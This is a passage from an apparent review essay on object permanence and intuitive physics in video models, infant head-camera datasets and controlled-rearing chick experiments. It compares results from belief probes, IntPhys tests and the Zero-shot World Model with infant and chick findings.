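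V-JEPA began with no representation of objects and learned to distinguish vanishing, jumping and shape-changing objects from normal ones with near-perfect accuracy in simple scenes, so this discrimination does not require innate knowledge of objects. This is only limited evidence against the core knowledge hypothesis, because the hypothesis concerns a system that represents objects as solid and lasting, and the evidence for V-JEPA is weakest on solidity. Fast-habituating infants pass the drawbridge test of solidity at three and a half months. A video model that passed the platform test after training on an amount of video comparable to those infants' visual experience would be much stronger evidence against the hypothesis.

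## What a video model keeps of a hidden object

A surprise score shows only indirectly what a network predicted for the place where an object went out of sight. In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) first measured ordinary surprise scores on films of magic tricks whose surprising moments had been rated by viewers. V-JEPA 2's error followed the amount of motion in the film, not the moments viewers had rated as surprising. They then built a test that directly reads the model's prediction for the hidden region. They call it a belief probe, though "belief" is only their name for the measurement.

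### The belief probe

The test uses simple computer-drawn scenes in which a ball moves along a row at constant speed. Each scene has one version in which the ball keeps moving and another in which it vanishes partway through. The two versions are identical until the ball vanishes, and after that they differ only within the strip the ball would travel along.

1. From the moment the ball might vanish, a program removes the strip from the network's input. Nothing in the picture covers the ball. The network simply doesn't receive that part.
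2. The encoder processes the rest, and the predictor estimates the encoding of the missing strip. Neither network learns anything during the test.
3. The same encoder processes both complete versions, which gives one reference encoding with the ball and one without.
4. At the ball's expected position, the program checks which reference the estimate is closer to, once for every 0.27 seconds of video.

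P(present) is the share of 60 scenes in which the estimate is closer to the version with the ball. A second measure shows how close the call was:

e = ( ‖z − z_absent‖ − ‖z − z_present‖ ) / ‖z_present − z_absent‖

Here z is the predictor's estimate, the other two are the references, and a positive e means the estimate is closer to the version with the ball.

Xie and Alanwar ran the same test on scenes in which no ball ever appeared. Only the amount by which the main score exceeds the score on this never-shown control counts as evidence of memory. A score of 0.5 would be the wrong baseline because a predictor that filled the strip with plain background would score near zero, while one that tended to add balls everywhere would score high without any memory.

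V-JEPA 2 comes in three sizes, called ViT-L, ViT-H and ViT-g from smallest to largest. The table gives P(present) for ViT-H.

| Seconds out of sight | 0 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 1.07 | 1.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving ball | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Moving ball, never shown | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Stationary ball | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
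| Stationary ball, never shown | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The moving ball is missing from the prediction after a single step at all three model sizes. A ball that had stopped before it disappeared from view stays in the prediction longer. From half a second onwards, the prediction contains it in 41% of scenes on average for ViT-H, 16% for ViT-L and 13% for ViT-g. But a program that copied the last visible view would score 97% or 98%.

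Infants do much better on similar tests. The five-month-olds in the drawbridge experiment remembered a stationary box for at least three seconds, and infants half that age notice when an object moves from behind one screen to behind another without appearing in the gap. To notice this, they must keep track of a moving object while it is hidden, which is what V-JEPA 2 does worst. The comparison is loose because infants can see the screen hiding the object, while the network is just missing part of its input.

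The result also makes short memory a less convincing explanation for V-JEPA's failures on IntPhys 2, because in the belief probe the ball disappears from the network's prediction while the frames that show it are still in the input.

### Where the ball gets lost

The encoder is not the cause of the failure. When the ball is in plain view, a simple classifier can detect it from the encoder's output with an accuracy of 1.00, even when its radius is only four pixels. This shows only that the encoder can represent a visible ball. In a harder test, an opaque box closes over the ball and carries it along. A classifier can still identify the contents from the encoding of the closed box, with an accuracy of 0.91 to 1.00, for the full three and a half seconds tested. The encoder processes the whole clip at once, so its encoding of the closed box can draw on earlier frames in which the ball was visible.

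The predictor could also use those frames, but when a moving box opened after half a second, P(present) was 0.05. When Xie and Alanwar also applied the encoder's classifier to the predictor's output, the classifier found the ball in 2% of scenes.

The ball still leaves a trace in the predictor's output. For the moving ball, e fell only from +0.014 to −0.030 when P(present) dropped from 0.92 to 0.00, and it stayed above the −0.094 of the never-shown control. A new classifier, trained on the predictor's output, could tell scenes that had contained a ball from scenes that had not at least 99% of the time. The prediction therefore reflects that there was a ball earlier, but it does not predict that the ball is still there. A robot that planned with this predictor would plan as if the ball had gone, although one could call the trace a weak form of permanence.

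### Why the masks may matter

V-JEPA's training hides the same blocks in every frame of a clip. Xie and Alanwar hypothesize that if a block's surroundings remain visible, a predictor can fill it in from what is next to it at that moment and may need little information from earlier frames. Two of their results fit this hypothesis. In one test, the last four frames showed the ball in the strip again, so the predictor had evidence of it from both before and after the gap. Only the result for the time step next to the reappearance changed, from 0.00 to 0.15.

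The other result is an exception to the main finding. V-JEPA's training hides about 90% of the picture, but the belief probe leaves most of it visible. When Xie and Alanwar hid the block ahead of the ball in every frame, along with 90% of the remaining context, ViT-H kept the moving ball for 1.1 seconds, with P(present) still at 0.90, against at most 0.02 in the control. With few neighbours to copy from, ViT-H evidently used the ball's past. ViT-L and ViT-g still lost the ball within 0.3 seconds.

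Results from further training count against the hypothesis. When ViT-L continued training on natural video with masks of the same kind, it came to keep a hidden moving ball for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds, so these masks alone can't cause the failure. The new training differed from the original in several other ways, and nobody has isolated which one mattered. The same runs still lost a stationary ball. With a mixture that added masks running from a random moment to the end of the clip, the model kept a stationary ball throughout, but in 82% of scenes it placed a moving ball where it had last been visible after 0.8 seconds of hiding. The two recipes seem to have taught separate habits rather than a single concept of object permanence.

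### Teaching containment

Xie and Alanwar then trained only the predictor, for 3,000 steps, on synthetic scenes in which a ball enters a box that later opens. P(present) for a ball in a moving box rose from 0.05 to 1.00, while the controls stayed at zero. The perfect score is unsurprising because the same drawing program produced the training and test scenes. The score was 0.85 to 0.97 over backgrounds from natural video. But in the strip test, the trained predictor kept predicting a ball for well over a second even when the final frames showed the strip empty.

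Accuracy on IntPhys also rose, from 84.2% to 93.3%. To find out why, Xie and Alanwar trained other copies of ViT-H on similar scenes without the special masks over the inside of the box.

| Training scenes | IntPhys accuracy (%) | P(present), moving ball after 1.07 s | P(present), ball in a moving box |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (released model) | 84.2 | 0.03 | at most 0.05 |
| Box masks | 93.3 | – | 1.00 |
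| No box masks, objects move | 94.3 | 0.88 | at most 0.30 |
| No box masks, nothing moves | 93.8 | 0.18 | at most 0.30 |
| No box masks, objects jump at random in every frame | 88.7 | 0.58 | at most 0.30 |

The copy that never saw anything move nearly matches the best IntPhys score but does worst of the three retrained copies on a hidden moving ball. Even training on scenes in which no object persists from one frame to the next raised the score by more than four points. The order of the last three also changes with the rule for computing the surprise score. In another experiment, Xie and Alanwar trained the encoder and predictor on videos of real hands closing over a coin. The model learned to distinguish a coin in the hand from one taken away beforehand, though it was tested on only a handful of events. Its IntPhys accuracy fell to about 30%, well below chance. A high IntPhys score is therefore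 poor evidence that a model keeps hidden objects in its predictions, and this applies to the 98% that Garrido and colleagues reported for the original V-JEPA.

Tests with containers also need a second control, in which the ball rolls out of the picture just as the box closes. When a moving box had a ball inside, Cosmos, which predicts the next piece of a video, gave the ball a higher probability than when the box had always been empty, but no higher than when the ball had rolled away. It apparently kept the information that a ball was around, but not that it was in the box. When the box stayed still, Cosmos passed both controls.

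### Drawing what comes next

Video generators are tested more strictly, because they have to produce the hidden object again. For *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 150 programs that animate scenes modelled partly on infant experiments, such as balls in tunnels, objects under moving cups and supports that slide away. Given a text prompt and the first half of a clip, a model generates the rest. Zhang and colleagues trained a model with 16 billion parameters on 1.5 million of these clips and compared it with 13 others. Twenty people chose between continuations shown in pairs, without knowing which model had made which.

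The trained model came third with a chess-style rating of 1,680, behind two commercial systems tied at 1,724. It came first when a moving screen covered stationary objects, third for objects in containers and eighth for collisions. V-JEPA, which uses a quite different method, also did badly on collisions, so contact between objects seems hard to learn from video.

The ranking is weak evidence about permanence. Each model took part in only about 50 comparisons, and the raters judged realism and agreement with the prompt at the same time. The trained model had been trained on the programs that generated the test, and its base model was not among the 14, so the effect of the training was not measured. Individual failures are easier to interpret. In one scene, three cups sit on a turntable with a ball under the front one, and the turntable makes a half turn. Seedance 2.5, which ranked fourth,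 turned the cups correctly but then revealed the ball under the cup now at the front, instead of the cup it started under. The two top-ranked systems both showed a ball rolling through a hole half its width.

Infants also take longer to learn how objects behave inside containers than behind screens, and V-JEPA 2 does worse with objects in boxes than with a stationary hidden ball. But the similarity is superficial, because infants are slow to notice that an object is too tall for its container, whereas the network's prediction omits the object inside the box altogether.

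### Which parts belong together

To keep a representation of an object, a system first has to treat the object as one thing. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (Li, Salehi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on still images. Vision transformers divide an image into small patches and encode each one. The researchers trained a classifier to decide from two encodings, x and y, whether the patches belong to the same object. The best version computed the score xᵀWy + b, with W and b learned, so it compared the two encodings directly instead of classifying each patch first.

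The classifier was right 90.2% of the time for DINOv2, which learns without labels by making its encodings of altered views of an image agree. It was right only 76.3% of the time for MAE, which learns by filling in missing pixels. Always answering "different" would score 72.6%. Grouping therefore depends on the training task, not only on the network's design.

A year later, Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, showed that the overall accuracy is flattering. The probability that the classifier joins two patches of one object falls with the distance d between them:

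P(same | d) = a·exp(−d/λ) + c

The constant λ sets how quickly the link weakens with distance, and c is its minimum strength. Accuracy on pairs from the same object was 97.5% for the smallest objects and 61.6% for the largest. The classifier was 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same class, such as two cars, than two objects of different classes. Partial occlusion made no difference once Singal controlled for size.

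Spelke describes almost the reverse in infants, whose early object representations keep two objects separate but don't include what kind of thing each one is. Infants also rely on seeing parts move together to perceive a partly hidden object as one thing, and a still image doesn't show motion.

*Object Concepts Emerge from Motion* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used that clue for training. A program estimates how each pixel moves between frames of driving video and groups neighbouring pixels that move alike. This works even for parked cars, because nearby things shift more across the picture than distant ones when the camera moves. The groups then serve as labels for a second network, which takes single images and learns to encode pixels similarly if they belong to the same group and differently if they don't. The network was trained on 48 million images. Judging by its feature maps,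 it distinguishes individual objects better than DINOv2 does. It also picks out some objects that were missing from the labels.

So motion carries enough information to teach a network to see separate objects in still pictures. But Liang and colleagues supplied the rule that things which move together belong together, and proponents of core knowledge hold that infants don't have to learn it. The experiment gives little evidence about whether a network would find the rule by itself.

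### Information that is present and information that is used

Most of these findings depend on classifiers that researchers train, and a classifier can find information that the network doesn't use. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, read physical plausibility from inside diffusion video generators, which turn noise into video step by step. In the best of them, a classifier could tell possible from impossible clips 81% of the time, although such generators often produce videos that break the same physical laws.

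In *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, Ghorbani (2026) objects that a diffusion model computes its output from those same internal values, so finding plausibility more easily inside than in the output may show only that it is easier to extract there. Esmati and colleagues had found no sign of plausibility in the compressed video that their generators take as input. Ghorbani showed that in one such model, a simple classifier misses plausibility in the compressed video, but a single fixed transformation makes it readable. Failing to read information from a network therefore doesn't prove that it is missing, and reading it successfully doesn't prove that the network uses it.

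Better evidence comes from altering a network and measuring the effect. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) found that a classifier can first tell possible from impossible events about a third of the way through V-JEPA 2's encoder, and that its accuracy declines again towards the output. When they suppressed the connections at that depth between patches close together in time, accuracy on IntPhys fell from 78.3% to 51.9%, about chance, while recognition of still images hardly declined. This identifies a computation that produces the information, but it doesn't show that the predictor relies on that information, because the measure was again a classifier's accuracy. Hristov and colleagues tested that link more directly by checking whether distances between V-JEPA 2's internal encodings help to predict its surprise scores. Adding these distances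 to simple facts about the scene and its motion raised the share of variation explained from 0.771 to 0.774, a negligible gain.

In the binding study, Li and colleagues took the part of DINOv2's encodings that indicates which patches of a picture belong to the same object, and shuffled it among the patches. The network's training error rose from 0.618 to 0.675, and a program that outlines individual objects from its encodings did worse. DINOv2 therefore seems to use this information for the task it was trained on, if the shuffling disturbed nothing else, which Li and colleagues assume but did not prove.

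The same distinction affects which measurement of a network we should compare with an infant's behaviour. An infant who looks longer at an impossible event is behaving differently because of the hidden object. The closest counterpart in V-JEPA 2 is its predictor's output, from which the ball in the box is missing, rather than what a classifier can recover from its encoder.

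## Training models on what young children and newborn chicks see

Most of the video models described so far learned from footage that adults chose to film and upload. V-JEPA 2 trained on over 1.73 million hours of it, according to *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*. A child who is awake for twelve hours a day would need almost 400 years to watch that much. When a network acquires object permanence from such footage, it shows that the concept can be learned from data, but not whether an infant's own experience would be enough. The original V-JEPA passed simple tests after training on only 128 hours of video, but those videos were tutorials, made to show viewers clearly what happens to the objects on camera.

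Some researchers train networks on recordings from cameras worn on children's heads to more closely approximate what infants see. One laboratory raises newborn chicks in chambers where a computer controls almost everything they see, then trains networks on the same views.

### Video from a child's head

SAYCam contains 472 hours of ordinary life at home, recorded by head cameras that three children wore for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. *The BabyView dataset* (Long, Sparks and colleagues, 2024) lists its weaknesses. The picture is small and often blurred, and the camera's narrow vertical view tends to cut off the child's hands and whatever they are holding. All three children are the first-born of academic parents.

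Long and colleagues recorded their own collection, BabyView, with sports cameras mounted on children's safety helmets. The camera's view spans 100 degrees vertically, so it can show an adult's face and the toy in the child's hand at the same time, and sensors record how the head moves. The 2025 version of their paper describes 868 hours of video from 31 families, with children from 5 months to 3 years old. The project has since released a 1,428-hour version and aims for 4,000 hours, which it counts as one year of a child's experience.

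Infants pass the first tests of object permanence months before either collection begins, so neither can show what children learn it from.

A head camera also doesn't record where the eyes point. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025) cites eye-tracking studies in which 80% of children's gaze fell within 20 degrees of the centre of the picture, so the centre is a rough guide to where they look. But their exact gaze still seems to matter. *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning* (2024) used recordings of 38 toddlers with both head cameras and eye trackers. The researchers cropped the video around the points where the toddlers looked and, for comparison, around random points. They concluded that the toddlers' gaze helps a network learn about objects.

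Parents also decide when to record and can delete any footage they choose. BabyView leaves out bath time, which would be useful for studying intuitive physics because many children watch things float, sink and pour in the bath.

### Recognising objects

Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake used SAYCam to study whether a network can learn to recognise kinds of objects from a child's recordings. They trained several standard self-supervised networks on still frames, starting from random values. Sheybani, Hansaria and colleagues report in *Curriculum Learning with Infant Egocentric Videos* (2023) that these networks reached as much as 70% of the performance of a strong network trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. Orhan and Lake's networks grouped pictures by the kind of thing shown, and their internal activity roughly marked where an object was.

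Orhan and Lake concluded in 2024 that a learner may be able to get this far without an innate ability to segment objects or an innate tendency to group things by kind. They also explained why this conclusion is provisional. The networks separated objects from their surroundings imperfectly, though more video might help, since all of SAYCam amounts to only about 40 days of a child's waking life. But the networks learned from video that a child had already organised by choosing where to go and what to pick up, and they used a training procedure that brains probably can't carry out.

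The result has two further limits. The researchers got most of the recognition scores by training classifiers on the finished network, and such scores can't show that the network itself uses the categories. Some of the networks also learned by matching their encodings of cropped and recoloured copies of the same frame. This training builds in the assumption that a thing stays the same when its colour or position changes, though that assumption is much weaker than core knowledge of objects.

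Long and colleagues later trained DINOv2 on several collections of first-person video. They measured how often a simple classifier could then name the object in an ImageNet photograph.

| Training data | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (random values) | 1.4 |
| SAYCam | 52.5 |
| BabyView, 430 hours | 52.2 |
| SAYCam and BabyView, 430 hours | 53.3 |
| SAYCam and BabyView, 868 hours | 53.3 |
| Ego4D, recorded by adults | 54.4 |
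| ImageNet | 77.6 |

Models trained on the combined children's recordings reach 69% of the ImageNet-trained score, almost exactly Orhan and Lake's figure, but Long and colleagues interpret the result more pessimistically. Training on BabyView's sharper and more varied video worked no better than training on SAYCam's, and doubling the amount of BabyView video didn't help. Extending the trend, they estimated that matching people would take more than ten million hours of video, or over a thousand years of continuous viewing.

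I would not rely on that last number, because it extends a line fitted to about a thousand hours by a factor of nearly ten thousand. The test is also unfair to children's video, since toddlers couldn't name all of ImageNet's categories either, as Long and colleagues acknowledge. The comparison with Ego4D is more informative. Adults recorded that larger, more diverse collection, yet a network trained on it does hardly better. So the difficulty seems to come from everyday first-person video in general. A child sees the same few cups and chairs thousands of times, while current networks do best with a wide variety of well-framed pictures.

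Still frames also leave out motion. *Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective* (2024) reports on networks trained instead on video from one child's perspective. The networks could learn action categories from a few labelled examples and fill in missing stretches of video. These results don't show whether the networks predicted that hidden objects would persist.

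### A physics test that every model fails

Su and colleagues trained a V-JEPA model on SAYCam and tested it on IntPhys 2, on which people score 96%. They compared it with three existing models.

| Model | Training video | Accuracy on IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | SAYCam | 0.50 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 1.73 million hours, mixed sources | 0.52 |
| VideoMAE | SAYCam | 0.53 |
| V-JEPA | 128 hours of tutorials | 0.54 |

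V-JEPA 2 was the only model that had seen far more video than the SAYCam model, yet it scored lower than two models that had seen a few hundred hours or less. Su and colleagues infer that changing the amount and type of video may not be enough for current designs to learn intuitive physics, and they suggest adding data on a learner's own actions and movements. They acknowledge that their experiment is limited because SAYCam is far smaller than a child's visual experience and contains nothing about what the child did or felt.

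The scores don't justify ranking the training sets. The part of IntPhys 2 used for the test has 506 pairs. If the pairs are independent, random guessing would score between about 0.46 and 0.54 95% of the time, and all four models are in that range. Each score is also the model's best over several context lengths.

When every model scores near chance, several explanations fit equally well. Video may lack the necessary information. The information may be there, but the network may drop a hidden object from its predictions within a second, as V-JEPA 2 did in Xie and Alanwar's belief probe. Or an error averaged over a busy scene may be too noisy to show what the network has learned. Any of these would produce a score of about 0.5, whatever video the model was trained on.

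The tutorial model's results are a reason to doubt the first explanation. Garrido and colleagues had found that it scored well above chance on the older, simpler IntPhys, so a model can learn something about hidden objects from a modest amount of video and still score near chance on IntPhys 2. A better experiment would test the SAYCam model on the older IntPhys alongside a tutorial model of the same size with the same amount of training. Su and colleagues compared the tutorial model with a smaller SAYCam model, which they trained for 12,000 steps instead of the usual 60,000.

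Even an easier test would need a check on where in the picture the error arises. When Xu and Cai ran this check on a V-JEPA model trained on SAYCam, most of its apparent success on continuity disappeared.

Su and colleagues did not train any model with actions or movement, so their results don't test the proposal that a learner needs to act, which may still be right. The design of the model may also matter as much as the data. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) reports that a differently built network, the Zero-shot World Model, succeeded on other tests after training on BabyView.

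### From slow and blurred to fast and sharp

Networks usually get their training examples in random order, while an infant's view changes with age. Researchers at Indiana University used head-camera recordings to describe this change. In the first months, scenes change slowly, and faces, ceilings and other large, stable things often fill the view. Sitting, reaching and crawling later bring objects closer and make the view change faster.

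Sheybani and colleagues tested whether this order helps a network. They used recordings from infants aged 2 to 4 months, 6 to 8 months and 10 to 12 months, with nine or ten infants and about 40 hours of video in each group. They trained one copy of VideoMAE on the groups from youngest to oldest and another from oldest to youngest. Other copies trained on a random mixture or began with recordings from adults. They then measured how well a simple classifier could use each network to recognise actions and how toys moved.

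The natural order gave the best results and the reversed order the worst. The network that started with the youngest infants' video was already ahead after the first stage, before any network had seen a second age group. The natural order's advantage therefore doesn't come from ending on older infants' video, which might be closer to the test videos.

The youngest infants' video is apparently such a good start because it is simple. Sheybani and colleagues removed differences in speed by reducing every clip to a single frame, and differences in clutter by choosing frames with a similar share of edges. Both changes greatly narrowed the gap between the natural and reversed orders. The natural order also had an advantage with two other kinds of self-supervised learning, though a smaller one. The advantage shrank with longer training, so the order seems to affect how quickly a network learns more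 than what it can eventually learn.

Infants' surroundings change, and so do their eyes. Newborns see a blurred world with little colour, while a head camera films a sharp, colourful one. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (Cai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) imitates infant vision with a training schedule called CATDiet, in which pictures start heavily blurred and nearly grey and become sharp and colourful in five stages. An extra term in the training error makes the encodings of neighbouring video frames more similar, since these frames usually show the same thing.

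The main measure was a scaled error rate on damaged pictures, such as noisy or foggy ones. With the colour schedule alone, the error was 84.8 in the natural order, 87.3 with the stages shuffled and 94.1 in reverse. Training in full colour throughout gave 90.8. The complete schedule, which combined blur, colour and continuity, reduced the error to 72.0.

Cai and colleagues then used the schedule for the first 30% of training on recordings from one SAYCam child. With this schedule, one of their networks recognised 63% of objects in that child's surroundings, compared with 56% when they shuffled the early stages and 55% with standard training. All four network designs did best on this test with the infant-like schedule, but two of the four did best on ordinary photographs with standard training.

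Cai and colleagues' claim about depth is weaker. They rendered three scenes modelled on the visual cliff, an experiment in which infants hesitate to crawl over a sheet of glass above a drop. A classifier reading the CATDiet network correctly judged which of two markers was closer in all three scenes, while one reading the shuffled version failed. They take this as a sign that depth perception is learned and not innate. But the network started with no knowledge of depth, so any it had at the end had to come from training, and the classifier had learned from labelled examples of depth. The experiment would come out the same whether infants learn depth perception in this way or are born with it.

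### Seeing everything once

Most of these networks train on the same recordings many times in shuffled order, while a child sees each event once. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers has argued that this difference alone undermines conclusions about children drawn from such models.

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) responded to the objection in *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* with BabyCL, a system that learns to connect words with what they refer to. It trains on 221 hours of one SAYCam child's video, in chronological order, and transcripts of what adults said to the child. In the test, it gets a word such as "ball" and must pick the matching picture from four, so chance accuracy is 25%.

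- A network that went through the shuffled recordings 400 times scored 57%.
- A similar network that went through them once, in order, scored 28%.
- A network that went through them once but revisited each item about six times from a store of past examples scored 36%.
- BabyCL, which also divides the stream into events of about three minutes and learns from the video itself as well as from the words, scored 43%.

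So training in the order of a child's life is possible, but it considerably reduces accuracy. BabyCL is also only loosely "single pass", because its stores hold up to 60% of the stream and it trains on their contents repeatedly. An infant surely remembers some of what it has seen, but hardly more than half of it frame by frame. When the stores held 12% of the stream, BabyCL's best score fell from 45% to 38%, only about a point above the simpler network with replay.

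This matters for the physics results too, because V-JEPA also trained on its tutorials many times. If a single pass hurts object naming this much, it might also hurt learning that hidden objects persist, but none of these studies tested this.

### Chicks in a virtual world

Even the best recordings cover a small part of a child's life. No ethical experiment could control everything a human infant sees, but an experiment with chicks can. *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (2021) points out that chicks can walk on their first day and don't need a parent. An experimenter can therefore hatch them in the dark and decide what they see from then on. Chicks also imprint, becoming attached to an object they see early on and trying to stay near it. When the object goes out of sight, the place where a chick waits indicates where it expects the object to be.

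Wood, Ullman, Spelke and colleagues (2024), in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, raised 16 chicks this way. Each chick lived alone in a white plastic chamber, about 66 by 42 centimetres, with a computer screen on each of two opposite walls. The chamber contained no solid objects, and the chicks were fed grain because a heap of grain doesn't keep a fixed shape. Researchers wearing night-vision goggles carried the chicks there in darkness. Cameras in the ceiling tracked the chicks day and night, and a video game engine ran the experiment without a person present.

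For the first four days, eight of the chicks saw a single red object moving around an empty virtual room, and nothing ever passed in front of it. From the fifth day on, whenever a chick walked over to the object, two virtual barriers rose from the floor, one on each side of it. In some trials, the object then moved behind one of the barriers. In others, a barrier slid in front of the object and carried it, out of sight, back to where the barrier had started. The object stayed hidden for two minutes.

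The chicks had never seen one thing hide another, yet in the first minute all eight spent more time at the correct barrier when the object had moved behind it. Seven of the eight also did so when the barrier had carried the object away. Their preference weakened in the second minute. The sample was small, but each chick completed over 700 trials, so chance is unlikely to explain an individual chick's behaviour.

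### A world where objects jump

The other eight chicks grew up with barriers from the start. For four of them, the object always came out from behind the barrier it had gone behind. In the unnatural world shown to the other four, an object that went behind one barrier always came out from behind the other. Both worlds were equally predictable, and each chick saw thousands of these events in four days. In the later tests, the barriers stayed up, so the chicks got no new information about where the object was.

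All four chicks from the unnatural world waited more at the barrier the object had gone behind, as did the chicks from the natural world. If chicks learned where hidden objects go from these events, those from the unnatural world should have waited at the opposite barrier. Wood and colleagues conclude that object permanence develops before hatching and persists despite contrary evidence.

This conclusion is somewhat broader than the experiment supports. Events in the unnatural world contradicted the idea that objects move along continuous paths, but not that they continue to exist, since the object always came back. A chick could also pass this test by going to the last place where it saw the object, a shortcut that was also open to Voudouris and colleagues' software agents. The trials with the moving barrier count against this explanation, because the chick last saw the object in the middle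 of the room, but the researchers gave those trials only to the first eight chicks. A chick from the unnatural world might even have known that the object would reappear on the other side and still have gone to where it disappeared. The researchers measured where the chick stood but did not separately measure surprise.

Experience also matters more than the paper's title suggests. Wood and colleagues describe earlier work in which chicks raised with an object that visibly jumped from place to place developed impaired object permanence. So chicks need to see objects move smoothly in plain view, although they don't need to see objects being hidden, and jumps that happen out of sight don't change their behaviour. All the chicks in the 2024 experiments had seen days of smooth, visible motion before their first test.

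Wood and colleagues suggest how a brain might acquire such an expectation before it has seen anything. Before birth or hatching, waves of spontaneous activity sweep across the retina. Each wave is a connected patch that moves along a continuous path, as an object does. Connections between nerve cells strengthen according to the timing of their activity, which favours patterns that persist over time. The waves and this form of learning could together train the visual system to expect things that persist and move continuously, and a critical period that ends early might then fix the expectation in place. The chick experiments didn't test this hypothesis. If it is right, the distinction between innate and learned is less clear, because the chick hatches with an expectation that its brain learned from activity in its own retina.

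### Giving networks the chicks' view

The chicks' world is simple enough for researchers to rebuild it for a network. In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (2024), Pandey, Lee and colleagues raised chicks with a single object and recreated their chambers in a video game engine. They moved a simulated animal through the virtual chambers, recorded what it would see, and trained networks on the recordings. Then they compared the networks and chicks on the same task, recognising the object from unfamiliar angles. *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (2021) is an earlier paper from the same line of work.

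*Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023) used this method with vision transformers, which have few built-in assumptions about images. The models learned without labels, using the closeness of frames in time as the training signal. After training on the chicks' view, they solved the same recognition tasks as the chicks. The models did not need far more data than the chicks, at least for one object in a bare room, contrary to a common assumption about such networks.

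Shared failures are better evidence of similar learning than shared successes, because a capable system can succeed for many reasons. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features of Objects* reports three experiments in which chicks learned to recognise virtual objects with ordinary surfaces, but not line drawings of the same objects. *Common visual learning constraints in transformers and newborn brains* then simulated these experiments with networks and found constraints that the networks share with the chicks.

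Pandey and colleagues propose that a newborn's visual system gradually fits itself to the patterns in its surroundings through a blind process like evolution. This seems to conflict with the finding that thousands of contrary events did not change how the chicks searched, though Justin Wood is an author of both papers. Both can be true if recognition depends on experience after hatching but the basic expectation about hidden objects is already present at hatching.

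These matched studies tested recognition, not object permanence. The most informative comparison would be to train a network on the unnatural world. A network that starts from random values and learns only to predict its input has no built-in preference for continuous motion. Provided its memory spans the time an object stays hidden (up to 20 seconds), it should learn to predict that the object will reappear behind the opposite barrier, because in that world it always does. If so, it would differ from the chicks on an expectation they are supposed to share, even with identical input. One could then first train the network on simulated retinal waves and test whether it favours continuous motion despite the unnatural input, as the chicks did. *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026) explores this kind of prenatal training, focusing on how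 the visual system is organised.

### From chicks to human infants

The chick results show that an animal can search for hidden objects without having seen one object hide another, so not every brain has to learn object permanence by watching things disappear and return. They also make the core knowledge hypothesis more plausible for humans, since retinal waves and the timing-based learning rule occur in mammals as well as birds.

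But a chick has to follow its mother within days of hatching, so evolution may have equipped it with abilities that a human baby, who can't go anywhere for months, has time to learn. Wood and colleagues leave open how far their finding extends to animals that mature more slowly and learn more flexibly. Even if a network learned object permanence from recordings of an infant's first ten weeks, before infants first succeed in looking tests, the chicks would still be a reason to suspect that human infants don't need to learn it that way.

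## The order in which abilities appear during training

A network that ends up with an infant's abilities may have acquired them in a different order. Researchers check this by testing checkpoints saved during training, which works only if the model acquires the abilities at all. The small V-JEPA that Xu and Cai trained on BabyView was still near chance on its physics test when training ended, so there is no order to compare with that of infants.

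The Zero-shot World Model is a better candidate because it learned several abilities from the same child's-eye video. Aw, Kotar and colleagues at Stanford University describe it in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*.

### Predicting a frame from a tenth of it

For each training example, a program picks two frames of a video, between 150 and 450 milliseconds apart, and cuts each into 1,024 small patches. The network receives the whole first frame and a random 10% of the patches of the second. It then predicts the second frame, and training reduces

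error = average of ‖ f₂ − Ψ( f₁, 10% of f₂ ) ‖²

where f₁ and f₂ are the frames, Ψ is the network, and the double bars stand for the difference in pixel values.

About a hundred patches are too few to show what everything in the second frame looks like, so the network has to take appearance from the first frame. The first frame doesn't show how things are about to move, so for that the network has to rely on the patches, which show where a few bits of the scene have gone. On 100 test videos, revealing 10% of the second frame removed 90% of the prediction error. When Aw and colleagues hid equal shares of both frames instead, the model was much worse at estimating motion and depth and at finding objects.

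Researchers can therefore use the trained network as a simulator and control it by editing patches. They make a small change to the input, run the network with and without it, and measure how the two predictions differ. "Zero-shot" in the model's name means that no test involves training a classifier on labelled examples.

To measure motion, the researchers add a small white dot to a point in the first frame. The network's prediction carries the dot along with the surface under it, so the point has moved to the place where the predictions with and without the dot differ most. To measure depth, they replace the first and second frames with two pictures taken at the same instant from different positions, like the views of two eyes. Nearby things shift more between the two views than distant things do, so a point whose dot moves less is farther away.

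### Finding an object by moving one patch

Suppose a photograph shows a mug on a table, and the task is to mark every pixel of the mug.

1. The photograph serves as the first frame, and the second frame starts out hidden.
2. A program copies one patch of the mug into the second frame, but 25 to 35 pixels away from its original position, say to the right.
3. It also reveals patches in the corners of the second frame, exactly as they are in the photograph.
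4. The network predicts the rest. In its training videos, the parts of a thing usually moved together, so it predicts the whole mug shifted to the right on a table that has stayed put.
5. The white-dot method measures how far each part of the picture has moved between the photograph and the prediction. The parts that moved far enough count as the mug.
6. The program repeats this for eight directions and combines the results.

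The corners matter because a patch can also move when the camera turns. Without them, the network might shift the table along with the mug.

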